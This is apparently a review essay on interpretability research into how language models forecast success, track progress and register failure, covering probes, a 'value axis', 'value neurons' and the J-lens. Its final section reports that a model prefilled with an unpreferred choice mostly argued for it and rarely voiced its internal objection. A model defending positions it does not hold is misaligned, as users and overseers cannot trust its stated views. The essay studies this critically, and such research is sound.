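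On MATH, GPT-OSS at high reasoning was 92.0% accurate and cost $40.00. Probe-based routing reached 92.1% for $12.56, a saving of almost 70%, but medium reasoning alone reached 91.4% for $11.78, so a similar saving was possible without a probe. On AIME 2025, routing matched high reasoning's 93.3% at about two thirds of the cost. On GSM8K, routing offered no real advantage over always using the 7B mathematics model.

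Better forecasts would help. A router that always knew which options would succeed could have reached 95.7% on MATH for $6.44.

### How much the model will write

Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so models don't necessarily write the most on the problems they are most likely to get wrong.

The length of a model's reasoning is partly predictable before the reasoning begins. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used activations at the token that opens the model's reasoning to predict how many reasoning tokens would follow. On MATH, the correlation between predicted and actual lengths was above 0.8 in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

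The MATH benchmark has five levels of difficulty. Sheng and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the easiest level from the average for each harder level. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction and grew longer with difficulty. Adding their average to the models' activations generally lengthened the models' reasoning, and subtracting it shortened it. On a set of hard science questions, subtracting it cut one 32B model's average reasoning from 5,881 tokens to 266 and its accuracy from 56% to 17%.

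Because they built the vector from difficulty levels, this experiment can't distinguish a plan to write more from a representation of a harder problem. Lugoloobi and Russell's "hard" direction also lengthened answers, which suggests the two overlap. But steering towards "hard" mostly lowered accuracy in their base model, which was prone to endless repetition, while moderate steering towards longer reasoning slightly improved the reasoning models' average accuracy in mathematics.

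Counting tasks help separate length from difficulty. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) gave instruction-tuned models tasks such as counting up or down, and fitted linear probes to predict the answer's length from activations at the end of the prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's average error on counting down was 5 tokens, compared with 150 for always guessing the median length. On GSM8K it was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for the median and 51 for a predictor based on the prompt's length and vocabulary.

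However, the probes for counting and for ordinary tasks may rely on different information. Merzouk and colleagues trained probes to predict the remaining length throughout an answer. Probes trained on counting did not beat the median baseline on ordinary tasks in any of 22 tests, while probes trained on ordinary tasks beat it on counting in 10 of 18 tests.

Only Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, directly compare planned response length in base and post-trained models. In four pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they trained small neural networks to predict, from the model's internal representations at the end of the prompt, how long the response would be and how many steps a mathematical solution would take. The predictions correlated strongly with the outcomes in the post-trained models and positively but more weakly in the base models.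 Dong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens these plans.

This is plausible, since base models don't learn to stop after answering. But the prompts also differed. The base models' prompts contained worked examples that ended with a written marker, while the post-trained models' prompts used a chat template. Some of the difference could come from the format or the examples.

### Progress and work already done

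A model that keeps track of its remaining work should revise its estimate when an attempt goes badly. Merzouk and colleagues tested this by comparing probes that read the activation at every token with a countdown from the estimate made at the end of the prompt. The probes were more accurate than the countdown by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and task. In Qwen3 4B, the estimate of remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", but fell by 0.7 at comparable positions. The model may represent that it has more work to do, or the probe may have learned only that "Wait" tends to come before a lot more text.

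Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, divided written reasoning into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a single activation came from. The best probe was right 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but only 21% on reasoning longer than 16,000 tokens. They warn that the probes may partly detect token position. If most solutions run to about 5,000 tokens, a probe that recognises token 4,000 can guess that the end is near without any information about the mathematics.

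Steering offers some evidence that a progress signal affects behaviour. *Overclocking LLM Reasoning* (Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf, 2025) reports that moving activations along a direction associated with progress shortened reasoning, in some cases by up to a factor of six with the same correct answer.

Progress through the text can differ from progress through the problem. *DyCon* (2026) used a language model to find where the correct answer first appeared in the reasoning of several models. The median was about a third of the way through for QwQ-32B and 43% for a 4B Qwen3 model. A progress probe could correctly place a model only 40% of the way through its text when the model had already found the answer.

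The amount of work a model has already done is even harder to separate from its position in the output. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to predict the number of tokens written so far from activations while a model summarises sentences, but that number is the current position. *LARFT* (2026), a study of training models to follow length instructions, predicts the length of the whole response from activations at its first and last tokens. The length can be decoded even from early layers at the last token, when the response is complete, but only from around layer 10 at the first token. This fits the idea that length so far is basic positional information, while planning future length takes more processing. The length training strengthened both signals.

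In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues propose the overall size of a model's activations as a signal of "reasoning intensity". This notion of effort differs from the amount of computation, because a standard language model applies the same layers to every token, however large its activations are.

There is little evidence that models represent effort spent as a distinct signal. A better test would compare two attempts at the same problem after the same number of tokens, one that had made steady progress and one that had abandoned several approaches. If a probe could tell them apart without relying on words such as "Wait", it would be detecting more than token position.

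## How does a model track whether an attempt is going well?

A forecast made before the answer can't register a wrong turn halfway through, but a running estimate can. Reinforcement learning theory defines the quantity that such an estimate should match. The *value* of a partial attempt is the chance that the model will succeed if it continues from there:

*V(sₜ) = E[r | sₜ]*

Here *sₜ* is the prompt plus everything the model has written up to step *t*, and *r* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Value depends on the model as well as the text, because a strong model may finish a partial proof that a weak one can't. Researchers can estimate value without looking at activations, by having the model complete the same partial attempt many times and counting how often it succeeds.

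The temporal-difference error is the change in value, here the estimated chance of success, from one step to the next. Suppose a model starts a geometry problem with an estimated 0.3 chance of solving it. When it identifies two similar triangles, the estimate rises to 0.8, an error of +0.5. It then makes a mistake in the last line and gives a wrong answer, so the final error is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. The two errors add up to −0.3, which is the outcome (0) minus the first estimate (0.3). This holds for any number of steps, because each estimate in between is added once and subtracted once. If the model had answered correctly, the errors would have been +0.5 and +0.2, which add up to 1 − 0.3.

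A network could therefore carry two related signals, one for how likely success is now and one for how much the last step changed that likelihood.

### Errors in games with visible scores

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for the second kind of signal in Llama 3 70B while it played simple games described in its prompt. In one game, the model chose Left or Right to enter one of two states, chose again, and received a reward. Over 30 rounds it often learned the best route. They split the model's activations into features and compared each feature with the temporal-difference errors of a standard learning algorithm fitted to the model's choices. The feature that best matched these errors, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with them. Switching that feature off made Llama earn less and play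 less like the algorithm.

Similar features appeared when Llama predicted the moves of a different agent crossing a grid, and when it predicted the next item in a random walk with no rewards. So these features seem to belong to a general way of learning from sequences, which the model can apply to its own moves or another agent's. The games also put the scores in the prompt, whereas a model working on a mathematics problem receives no scores along the way and has to judge its own progress.

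Demircan and colleagues attribute these features to next-token training. But Meta released both a base and an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B, and the argument is secure only for the base version.

### Building the value axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) also began with a game that has explicit scores, then tested the direction they found on tasks without explicit scores. Their main model was the post-trained Qwen3 8B.

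Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 conversations that simulate a guessing game. The player receives a paragraph from Wikipedia and must rewrite it to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash or naming a gemstone. The only feedback is +1 or −1. The player gets up to five tries at each paragraph, and the criterion stays the same throughout a conversation. At a randomly chosen paragraph, between the second and the sixth, the player discovers the criterion and satisfies it on the first try from then on. Claude wrote the player's turns because real games would have been noisy and hard to control. Qwen read the conversations but did not play.

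The axis comes from the first paragraph after the discovery. Suppose the criterion is a dash and the player writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." Until the dash appears, the attempt hasn't met the criterion, and afterwards it has. The researchers averaged Qwen's activations over the tokens after the dash and subtracted the average over the tokens before it. They then averaged these differences over all the conversations:

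*v = average over conversations of [mean(h | after) − mean(h | before)]*

The score for a new piece of text is the cosine similarity between *v* and the activation at each token, averaged across tokens. Most of the experiments used layer 21.

The axis separated tokens before the decisive moment from tokens after it with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 criteria not used to build the axis. However, the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that only tracked position within a paragraph could also pass this test.

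The tokens the axis promotes in Qwen's output are also ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues point to words of encouragement among the top 30, including Chinese expressions for "bonus points" and "figure out a way", but the two highest-ranked tokens mean "other problems" and "omission". The case for the axis therefore depends on how it behaves outside the game.

### The axis on mathematics and code

Qwen answered 455 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, and the researchers then asked it whether each answer was correct. Values on the axis were higher when they filled in "yes" as the reply than when they filled in "no". The result reversed when they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, so the axis doesn't simply respond to agreement. In the ten tokens before the reply, the axis already separated questions on which Qwen usually said "yes" from those on which it usually said "no", with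 an AUROC above 0.75.

The value along the axis also dropped sharply just before the model backtracked. The researchers collected ten solutions per question and searched for phrases such as "Wait", "Actually" and "I made a mistake". The value was lower on average in the 1,584 solutions that contained such a phrase than in the 2,966 that didn't, even at the same distance into the solution.

Both results concern how confident the model was or seemed to be. They don't show that the axis was higher when the answer was right. A model can be confident and wrong, as Gemma was about the Volvo bus, and an axis that tracked only confidence would be high then too.

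To test the axis against correctness, the researchers took 225 programming problems with correct solutions, made four altered versions of each solution, and presented all of them as Qwen's own answers. The original usually scored higher on the axis. The axis separated originals best from versions with shuffled lines, with a gap of 1.05 standard deviations between the averages, and next best from versions with single-character variable names, with a gap of 0.69. It was less able to distinguish originals from versions with logical bugs or syntax errors.

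Renaming variables consistently doesn't stop a program from working, yet the axis separated renamed versions from the originals better than it did versions with logical bugs or syntax errors. Qwen may reasonably predict that unreadable code will fail. But the axis may also partly measure how ordinary a text looks, since shuffled lines and one-letter names both make a program look strange. Comparing correct and incorrect attempts that look equally natural would help to separate these explanations.

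### Steering along the axis

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers added it to Qwen's activations at every token. Steering towards high value made the model more likely to predict that a partial solution would reach the right answer, and reduced the share of solutions with backtracking. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects. The results were similar in several layers above 21.

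On programming tasks, high-value steering produced shorter answers with fewer comments and type hints. Low-value steering produced long comments in which the model explained itself.

One of the paper's examples shows that this doesn't necessarily make the model more successful. The task is to decide whether one string can become another by repeatedly sorting parts of it into ascending order. Without steering, Qwen wrote a short program with type hints. With high-value steering, it wrote the same algorithm without the hints. Both programs incorrectly return "true" for changing "12" into "21", although sorting can never put the 2 first.

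The effect on backtracking supports the idea that the model uses something on this axis to decide whether to continue, since a low running estimate should prompt it to reconsider. However, the added vector could also have made the model's tone more hesitant, which would produce words like "Wait" and "Actually" whether or not the model had reassessed anything.

### How further training moves the axis

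Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen further and measured how this affected its readings on the axis. In one experiment they used DPO to make 50 copies of the model, each preferring a different arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", when choosing from a short list. The experimenters set these preferences themselves, without human raters. A model picked its target word 27% of the time before the training and 88% afterwards.

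The training did not mention confidence, but afterward the preferred word had the highest reading on the list in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. The increase also appeared in ordinary sentences containing the word, where it was roughly 25 times as large as for control words. In ten of the models, the rate rose from 24.1% to 35.9% when the word appeared in the assistant's reply, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% when it appeared in the user's message.

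The effect also appeared in unrelated tasks. When asked to include their preferred word in function and variable names, the trained models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Control words did not have this effect, and models trained to avoid a word wrote more when they had to use it.

Supervised fine-tuning had a similar effect. After the model was trained on school mathematics or multiple-choice science questions, its readings rose on the reference answers to new questions from the same set, but not on answers from the harder MATH benchmark.

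The researchers think that training teaches the model what counts as doing well, and that the axis tracks this. Some of the results also have a simpler explanation. Both kinds of training make certain text more probable, and the axis may be higher whenever the assistant's reply contains what the model would have written anyway. That would also explain the low readings for shuffled code. One could test between these explanations by training a model to produce an answer often while teaching it that the answer fails.

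### Was the axis there before post-training?

The experiments on Qwen3 8B can't settle this, because the model the researchers call "base" in the DPO comparison had already finished its post-training before they applied DPO. The only other model in which they built an axis, Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, had also finished its post-training. Its axis had an AUROC close to 0.8 on new criteria.

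Jiang and colleagues ran one comparison with a true base model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They gave it and the post-trained version identical tokens from 57,432 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, and read the axis at the last token before the answer. Among the quarter of prompts with the highest readings in the post-trained model, a third asked for information to be extracted from a supplied text, compared with none in the lowest quarter. Politically sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China, tended to have low readings. These patterns were nearly absent in the base model, and the researchers conclude that post-training installed them.

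That conclusion is reasonable for the patterns but not for the axis. The axis came from the post-trained model, so the base model may hold the same information along a different one. The readings also came from the end of a chat template, which is unfamiliar to a base model. The researchers say they didn't study whether pretraining or post-training produces the mechanism.

Two related papers suggest that at least part of this signal predates post-training. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) reports that a direction learned from rewards in a maze, which also induces backtracking and aligns with emotion concepts, already existed in the base model. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B that induces backtracking when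 added to the activations of a version DeepSeek fine-tuned for reasoning, but not when added to the base model's own. Fine-tuning seems to have given an existing direction a new use here. If the value axis has a similar history, a base model could contain the signal without acting on it.

### A probe trained on its own errors

The value axis is a single direction spread over the whole activation. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, asked whether a few neurons carry the information. They use "neuron" to mean one of the numbers in a layer's activation vector, not a unit inside the feed-forward block as in the work on hallucination neurons. Many of their experiments used versions of Qwen2.5 that other researchers had trained from the base model with RLVR.

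They trained a small two-layer network to estimate value from the activation at each token. A simple way to do this would be to train every estimate to match the final outcome. They used temporal-difference learning, which trains each estimate to match the next one and only the last to match the outcome. The training minimises the sum of the squared errors:

*L = Σ δₜ²*

In the geometry example, the errors of +0.5 and −0.8 would be squared and contribute 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89. The method also multiplies each later estimate by a discount factor, but Xu and colleagues set it to 0.99999, so it has almost no effect. They argue that training the probe directly on outcomes would let it rely on fixed properties of the question, while temporal-difference learning forces its estimates to be consistent from step to step.

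Their main test doesn't take advantage of this. It reads the estimate at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so the probe has only the question to use and the test measures a forecast rather than a running estimate. A supplementary test measured a verdict, which is easier, by probing the last token of the finished answer. The AUROC was mostly above 0.8 in four models.

The pruning test then measures how much of the activation the probe needs. The researchers added up the sizes of the probe's weights on each input neuron and removed the neurons with the smallest totals. The probe's AUROC hardly changed when only 1% of the neurons remained. They call these remaining neurons value neurons. The result held across several model families, and on programming and general instructions as well as mathematics.

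A few neurons are enough to predict success, but the other 99% may also carry information about it. The chance of success is a single number, and many different small sets of neurons might predict it. Similarly, most of the hallucination neurons in Gemma had close substitutes that the selection method left out.

### Neurons for surprises

The researchers trained a second probe to predict the temporal-difference error itself from the model's average activation over a paragraph of its solution. To measure this error, they estimated the model's chance of success at every paragraph break by having it complete the solution several times from there. The error for a paragraph is the change in that estimate from one break to the next. They then used the same pruning method to identify a small set of "dopamine neurons", named after brain cells that respond when a reward is larger or smaller than expected.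 The researchers present the name as an analogy of function only.

The illustrations show the activation of one neuron, number 1,517 in layer 5. It peaked when the model found a key step in a problem that it had seemed unlikely to solve but did. In another problem, which the model had seemed likely to solve but didn't, the activation dipped where the reasoning went wrong.

The overall correlation is weaker than these examples suggest. For the 7B model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged 0.281 across all layers, though individual layers may have higher correlations. That average excludes every paragraph that changed the chance of success by 0.3 or less, the threshold that gave the best result of the four the researchers tried. Including changes down to 0.1 lowered it to 0.152. The researchers also rescaled each neuron's activity using its average over the whole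 response, so the reading for an early paragraph depended partly on later text.

Still, the probe was useful for choosing between next steps. At each paragraph break, a model wrote four continuations and the probe picked one. On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for choosing by the model's own P(True). A probe trained on these problems also improved one model's results on school mathematics. The probe must therefore detect something about which next step is better, since the question is the same for all four continuations.

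### Removing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons to zero, one layer at a time, in the 7B model, which normally solved 75.2% of the 500 MATH problems. The table gives the model's accuracy after this change and after the same change to neurons chosen in other ways. "Next-token neurons" come from a probe trained to predict the next token instead of success, and Wanda is an existing method for finding the parts of a network that matter most.

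| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token neurons | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 71.6% | 65.8% |

The model's performance clearly depends on these neurons, but it is less clear that this is because they represent its chance of success. An accuracy of 1.2% suggests that the model can barely function, and removing anything essential to producing sensible text would have the same effect.

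There is one piece of evidence for a more specific role. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 cut accuracy on school mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8%, but left two tests of factual recall almost unchanged (one rose by 3.6 points and the other fell by 3.0). However, a general disturbance could produce the same contrast, because recalling a fact takes only a few words, while a mathematical solution can run to hundreds of tokens, with a chance of error at each one. The evidence would be stronger if the damaged model misjudged its progress, for example by abandoning good solutions and persisting with bad ones.

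Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and name two possible confounds. First, the value neurons may overlap with positions in the model's activations that routinely hold very large numbers, and setting those positions to zero can disrupt the model whatever they represent. Second, the neurons selected may vary between probes trained on different attempts. As a partial check, the researchers zeroed neurons chosen by four methods for finding unusually large or influential parts of a network. The most damaging of these reduced accuracy to 65.8%, a much smaller drop than zeroing the value neurons caused. However, this check covered only layer 2, and the largest drop from zeroing value neurons was in layer 5.

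### A small margin over question length

The same paper tests value neurons as a measure of the model's confidence before it answers. One of the methods it compares them with uses only the length of the question. The table gives the AUROC for four models on the MATH problems and on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | MATH, value neurons | MATH, question length | ARC, value neurons | ARC, question length |
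|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Value neurons average 0.67 and question length 0.62. Asking the models to state their confidence does worse, at 0.52. For the smallest model, question length beats the neurons on both sets. The comparison also slightly favours the neurons, because the researchers report the neurons' score at whichever pruning level worked best.

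The value neurons beat chance by 0.17, and question length alone beats it by 0.12. The small difference between them is weak evidence that a model assesses its own abilities before answering, because much of the probe's success could come from long questions tending to be hard. The neurons could still be using different information that is about as useful as length, and their average lead over length is 0.07 on ARC, compared with 0.03 on MATH. Adding question length to the probe's inputs, or comparing only questions of similar length, would show how much the neurons contribute beyond it.

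A score read from the prompt is the same for every attempt at a question, so it can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading AUROC can be here, using the example of a coding agent that attempted two tasks ten times each and solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that only knows each task's failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives every attempt the same score.

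In the larger datasets, over 99.9% of the comparisons used to compute an ordinary AUROC were between attempts at different tasks or by different models. When comparisons were limited to attempts by the same model at the same task, predictors based on the agent's behaviour did little better than chance early on. For agents built on three Llama 3 models, the AUROC was 0.517 after two turns and 0.653 after twenty. For a larger Qwen coding model, it stayed near chance (0.5) throughout. Probes on the activations of two other models also predicted poorly at the start of a run.

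Neither the value axis nor the value neurons have met a standard this demanding. The experiment that used a probe to choose between continuations comes closest, because it compared different steps in the same solution.

A model can track its progress well even if its early estimates predict the outcome poorly. If ten attempts at a task each have an even chance of success halfway through, a perfect running estimate would be 0.5 for all of them and couldn't distinguish the ones that will fail. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in agents doing long research tasks. The agents' stated confidence at the end separated failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.85, but none of the outward signals tested exceeded 0.60 at the halfway point. The agents often dropped one line of search and took up another, so early signs didn't reliably predict the final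 result. In such tasks, most of the temporal-difference errors occur after the halfway point.

### Value neurons in the untuned model

Xu and colleagues found that value neurons overlap between two models trained with RLVR from the same base, Qwen2.5 7B. The overlap alone is weak evidence about where the neurons came from, because the models might have inherited them from the base, or two similar kinds of training might have created them in the same places.

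An appendix compares the two trained models with their base model, Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers trained a value probe on each of the three models and listed its top 1% of neurons in layers 2 to 4. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of neurons on both by the number on either. The base model's list had an overlap of 0.283 with one trained model's list and 0.290 with the other's, compared with 0.005 for lists drawn at random. An overlap of 0.283 means that the two lists share about 44% of their neurons. The trained models' lists overlapped somewhat less with each other, at 0.236, as one would expect if each had started as the base model's list and then changed differently during training.

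The researchers conclude that value-related representations exist before reinforcement learning. This is plausible, but the overlap alone can't establish it. Positions with unusually large activations tend to persist through fine-tuning, so if the probes favour those positions, the lists would overlap regardless of what the neurons represent. The figure also doesn't show how much training changed the representations. Two probes trained on different attempts by the same model might also pick out many different neurons, and without that comparison, we can't distinguish changes caused by training from variation between probes.

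The appendix also doesn't report how well the base model's probe predicted success. Lugoloobi and colleagues partly fill this gap, since their probes could predict the same base model's success on MATH problems. The base model therefore already contains a forecast of success before RLVR. But those probes, too, read activations at the end of the prompt. The experiments on value neurons and the value axis don't show how well an untuned model's activations track its own attempt once it has started writing.

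## Do post-trained models register their own failures?

Researchers at Anthropic told Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model, not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied out an unrelated sentence. The model copied the sentence correctly, but its activations favoured the words "bridge" and "damn". In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report that words like "damn" are common in the post-trained model under this instruction and much rarer in its base model. They tentatively interpret these words as a sign that the model appraises its own thinking, but they haven't shown that failing to suppress the thought causes them.

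### Turning activations into words

The J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, uses a measurement of influence instead of labelled examples. A small change to the activation at one layer and token changes the last layer's activations at that token and later ones. For tiny changes this relationship is nearly linear, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe it.

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the activation's general effect with whatever it happens to do in that text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the Jacobians over many tokens and 1,000 short prompts, drawn from text similar to pretraining data:

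*J = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)*

Here *h(t)* is the activation at the chosen layer and token *t*, and *h_final(t′)* is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. Each layer has its own *J*. The model already contains a matrix *W* that converts last-layer activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary, so the two can be combined:

*lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))*

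The norm step rescales the result, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the words by probability shows which ones the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to output.

As a toy example that leaves out the rescaling, suppose an activation has only two numbers. Each unit of the first number adds 0.2 to the score for "fail" and 0.5 to the score for "wall", and each unit of the second adds 0.9 to "fail" and 0.1 to "wall". For the activation (1, 2), "fail" scores 0.2 + 1.8 = 2.0 and "wall" scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so "fail" comes first.

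An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and applies *W* directly to the activation. This works about as well in late layers but often produces gibberish in earlier ones, where the model encodes information differently.

The listed words needn't appear in the text. When the researchers asked Sonnet to count to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. But the lens can only show concepts that fit in a single token, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". The lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they only show predictions for the next token. Even in the layers between, the researchers can't make sense of some lists.

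In *J-space, open models*, a set of informal experiments largely run by an AI agent, Elie notes that the average also depends on the text used to compute it. In six open models, at most a quarter of a small change's immediate effect on the output carried over to the next token. A word on the list may therefore reflect what the model is disposed to say at that moment more than what it might say much later.

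### The J-space

Each word in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector at each layer. The J-space is the set of activations you can get by adding a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than about 10% of the variation in the activations.

This small part strongly influences what the model reports. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high on the J-lens list. When they replaced the "Soccer" vector with an equally strong "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby".

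For many such concepts, they then split the model's full representation into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest at the same strength did so in only 5%, although the rest made up about 93% of the representation's variance.

The J-space also contributes to reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic's research summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a test in which the model has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears on the J-lens list, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Deleting the most active J-space contents nearly eliminates multi-step reasoning but leaves the model fluent.

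These interventions make the J-lens more informative than a typical probe, because they show that the vectors it finds can affect the output. But they were done on words such as "Rugby" and "ant", so they don't show that "damn" affects what the model does.

### Trying not to think about something

Thought suppression is an unusual test because the failure doesn't appear in the text. A model can find an arithmetic mistake by rereading its output, but if it thinks about a forbidden concept while copying a sentence perfectly, it can register that failure only by using information about its own activations.

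Gurnee and colleagues tested 40 concepts, 30 of them famous names and 10 common nouns. They told the model either to think about the concept or not to think about it while writing a fixed sentence, and gave the base model the same task. Both models copied the sentence exactly in every trial.

The researchers then checked whether certain words reached the top five of the J-lens list at any token of the copied sentence, in any layer from 38% to 92% of the way through the network. The table gives the share of trials in which these words did.

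| Words on the J-lens list | Instruction | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words beginning with "fail" | Don't think about it | 17% | 93% |
| "damn" | Don't think about it | 30% | 82% |
| Either of these | Think about it | 0% | 0% |

The concept itself reached the top five in nearly every trial, in both models and under both instructions. The base model was therefore no better at suppressing it, and the models differed in the words that accompanied it.

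The instruction to think about the concept is an important control because it keeps the concept, the sentence and the double task the same, so none of these can explain the failure words. It also helps rule out chance. Counting every token and layer in that range gave a word many opportunities to reach the top five, but neither kind of failure word ever did under this instruction.

The base model's results were well above zero when it was told not to think about the concept, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing response more than it created a new one. The difference may also be smaller than it appears in the table. "Damn" stood out in the post-trained model's lists, and if the researchers chose which words to count after seeing those lists, they may have missed other words that the base model favours, such as "oops" or "impossible".

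### The failure or the instruction?

Gurnee and colleagues call this the most speculative of their interpretations. They showed that words such as "fail" depend on the suppression instruction and are much more common after post-training, but the instruction might produce these words even when the model hasn't failed. People who write "don't think about an elephant" often add that the reader has just failed. A model that learned this association could favour "fail" without representing anything about its own activations.

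The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the model failed in nearly every trial. A better comparison would keep the instruction the same and vary whether the model succeeds. Another experiment in the paper suggests that such a comparison is possible. When the researchers only mentioned a concept in the prompt, it usually appeared in the J-space while the model copied the sentence. The concept appeared about as often when they forbade the model to think about it, but much less often when they told the model it was irrelevant to the task.

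Researchers could try intermediate phrasings to find prompts on which suppression succeeds about half the time, then check whether the failure words appear mainly when suppression fails. They could also remove the forbidden concept's vector from the activations but leave the instruction in the prompt. If the failure causes the failure words, removing the concept should make them rarer. Researchers could also check which comes first, since a reaction to the word "bridge" shouldn't begin before "bridge" has appeared.

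The experiment with different phrasings also makes it unclear whether the model tries to suppress the concept at all. If forbidding a thought has the same effect as mentioning it, the concept may appear only because the model has read its name. The result would still be a failure, but there might be no attempt for the model to monitor.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects three responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache think a conscious machine would need two distinct properties, global availability and self-monitoring. Global availability means that many processes can use the same information. Self-monitoring includes estimating one's chances of reaching a goal, detecting one's errors and knowing the limits of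 one's knowledge. They suggested testing whether the J-space carries confidence and error signals, and Anthropic's researchers later reported the "damn" result.

Dehaene and Naccache call the result "something similar" to the error monitoring they had proposed. They say the words appear after the model fails to comply, but the published comparison doesn't establish that order. They also list the base model's having a workspace but seemingly no self-monitoring among the paper's most striking results. If the failure words are evidence of self-monitoring, however, the base model's 17% and 30% suggest that it has some too. The words are not evidence of self-monitoring in either model if the instruction alone produces them.

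Dehaene and Naccache's definition also covers much more than this experiment tested. A model could react to failed thought suppression and still have no useful estimate of whether its proof is correct. The 40 trials didn't vary the model's performance on any task that matters to a user, so the J-lens result can't be compared directly with the AUROC of a correctness probe.

### An objection the model rarely voices

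Gurnee and colleagues also made Sonnet appear to choose something it didn't prefer. They asked it to choose one outcome from each of several pairs with no generally accepted right answer, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food costs low. Where it had a clear preference, they asked again but wrote the beginning of its answer themselves, a technique called prefilling, so that it started by choosing the other option.

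Immediately after the unwanted choice, the word "BUT", in capitals, was prominent on the J-lens list. It was much less prominent in the base model given the same text. Three controls helped to narrow down the cause:

- The researchers prefilled the option the model preferred. "BUT" was much weaker, so it doesn't simply follow any choice between two options.
- They prefilled an obviously wrong choice for someone else, such as a campaigner against the high cost of living who opts to raise food prices. "BUT" was again much weaker, so a mismatch between a person and a preference isn't enough.
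- They prefilled a false statement, such as the wrong capital city. This tests whether any error or surprising text has the same effect, and "BUT" was much weaker here as well.

The model rarely stated the objection. In 88% of cases it argued for the option the researchers had chosen for it, and in 11% it ended its turn. In the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say it had no preferences. When the prefilled text contained a factual error or a wrong choice for someone else, the model defended the error or choice only 3% of the time. In nearly all the other cases it corrected the text or stopped.

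In the controls, other words of conflict, such as "false", "despite" and "although", appeared in both the base and post-trained models after factual errors and wrong choices for other people. This agrees with the earlier evidence that base models represent whether statements are true. Post-training added a strong response specifically to choices that conflict with the Assistant's own preferences.

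Even this comparison is weak, because the researchers picked choices that the post-trained model tends to reject, and the base model may not reject the same ones. If it has no preference against a choice, there would be no reason to expect a response when that choice is prefilled. A fairer test would first measure the base model's preferences, using prompts that suit a model without assistant training, and then prefill the options it tends to reject.

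"BUT" could also reflect the start of a counterargument more than a judgement that something has gone wrong. Reading the other choice may make the post-trained model more likely to produce its reasons for the option it prefers. This would still be information about a conflict with the model's preferences, but it wouldn't be a judgement of the model's performance, and the model hadn't made the choice itself.

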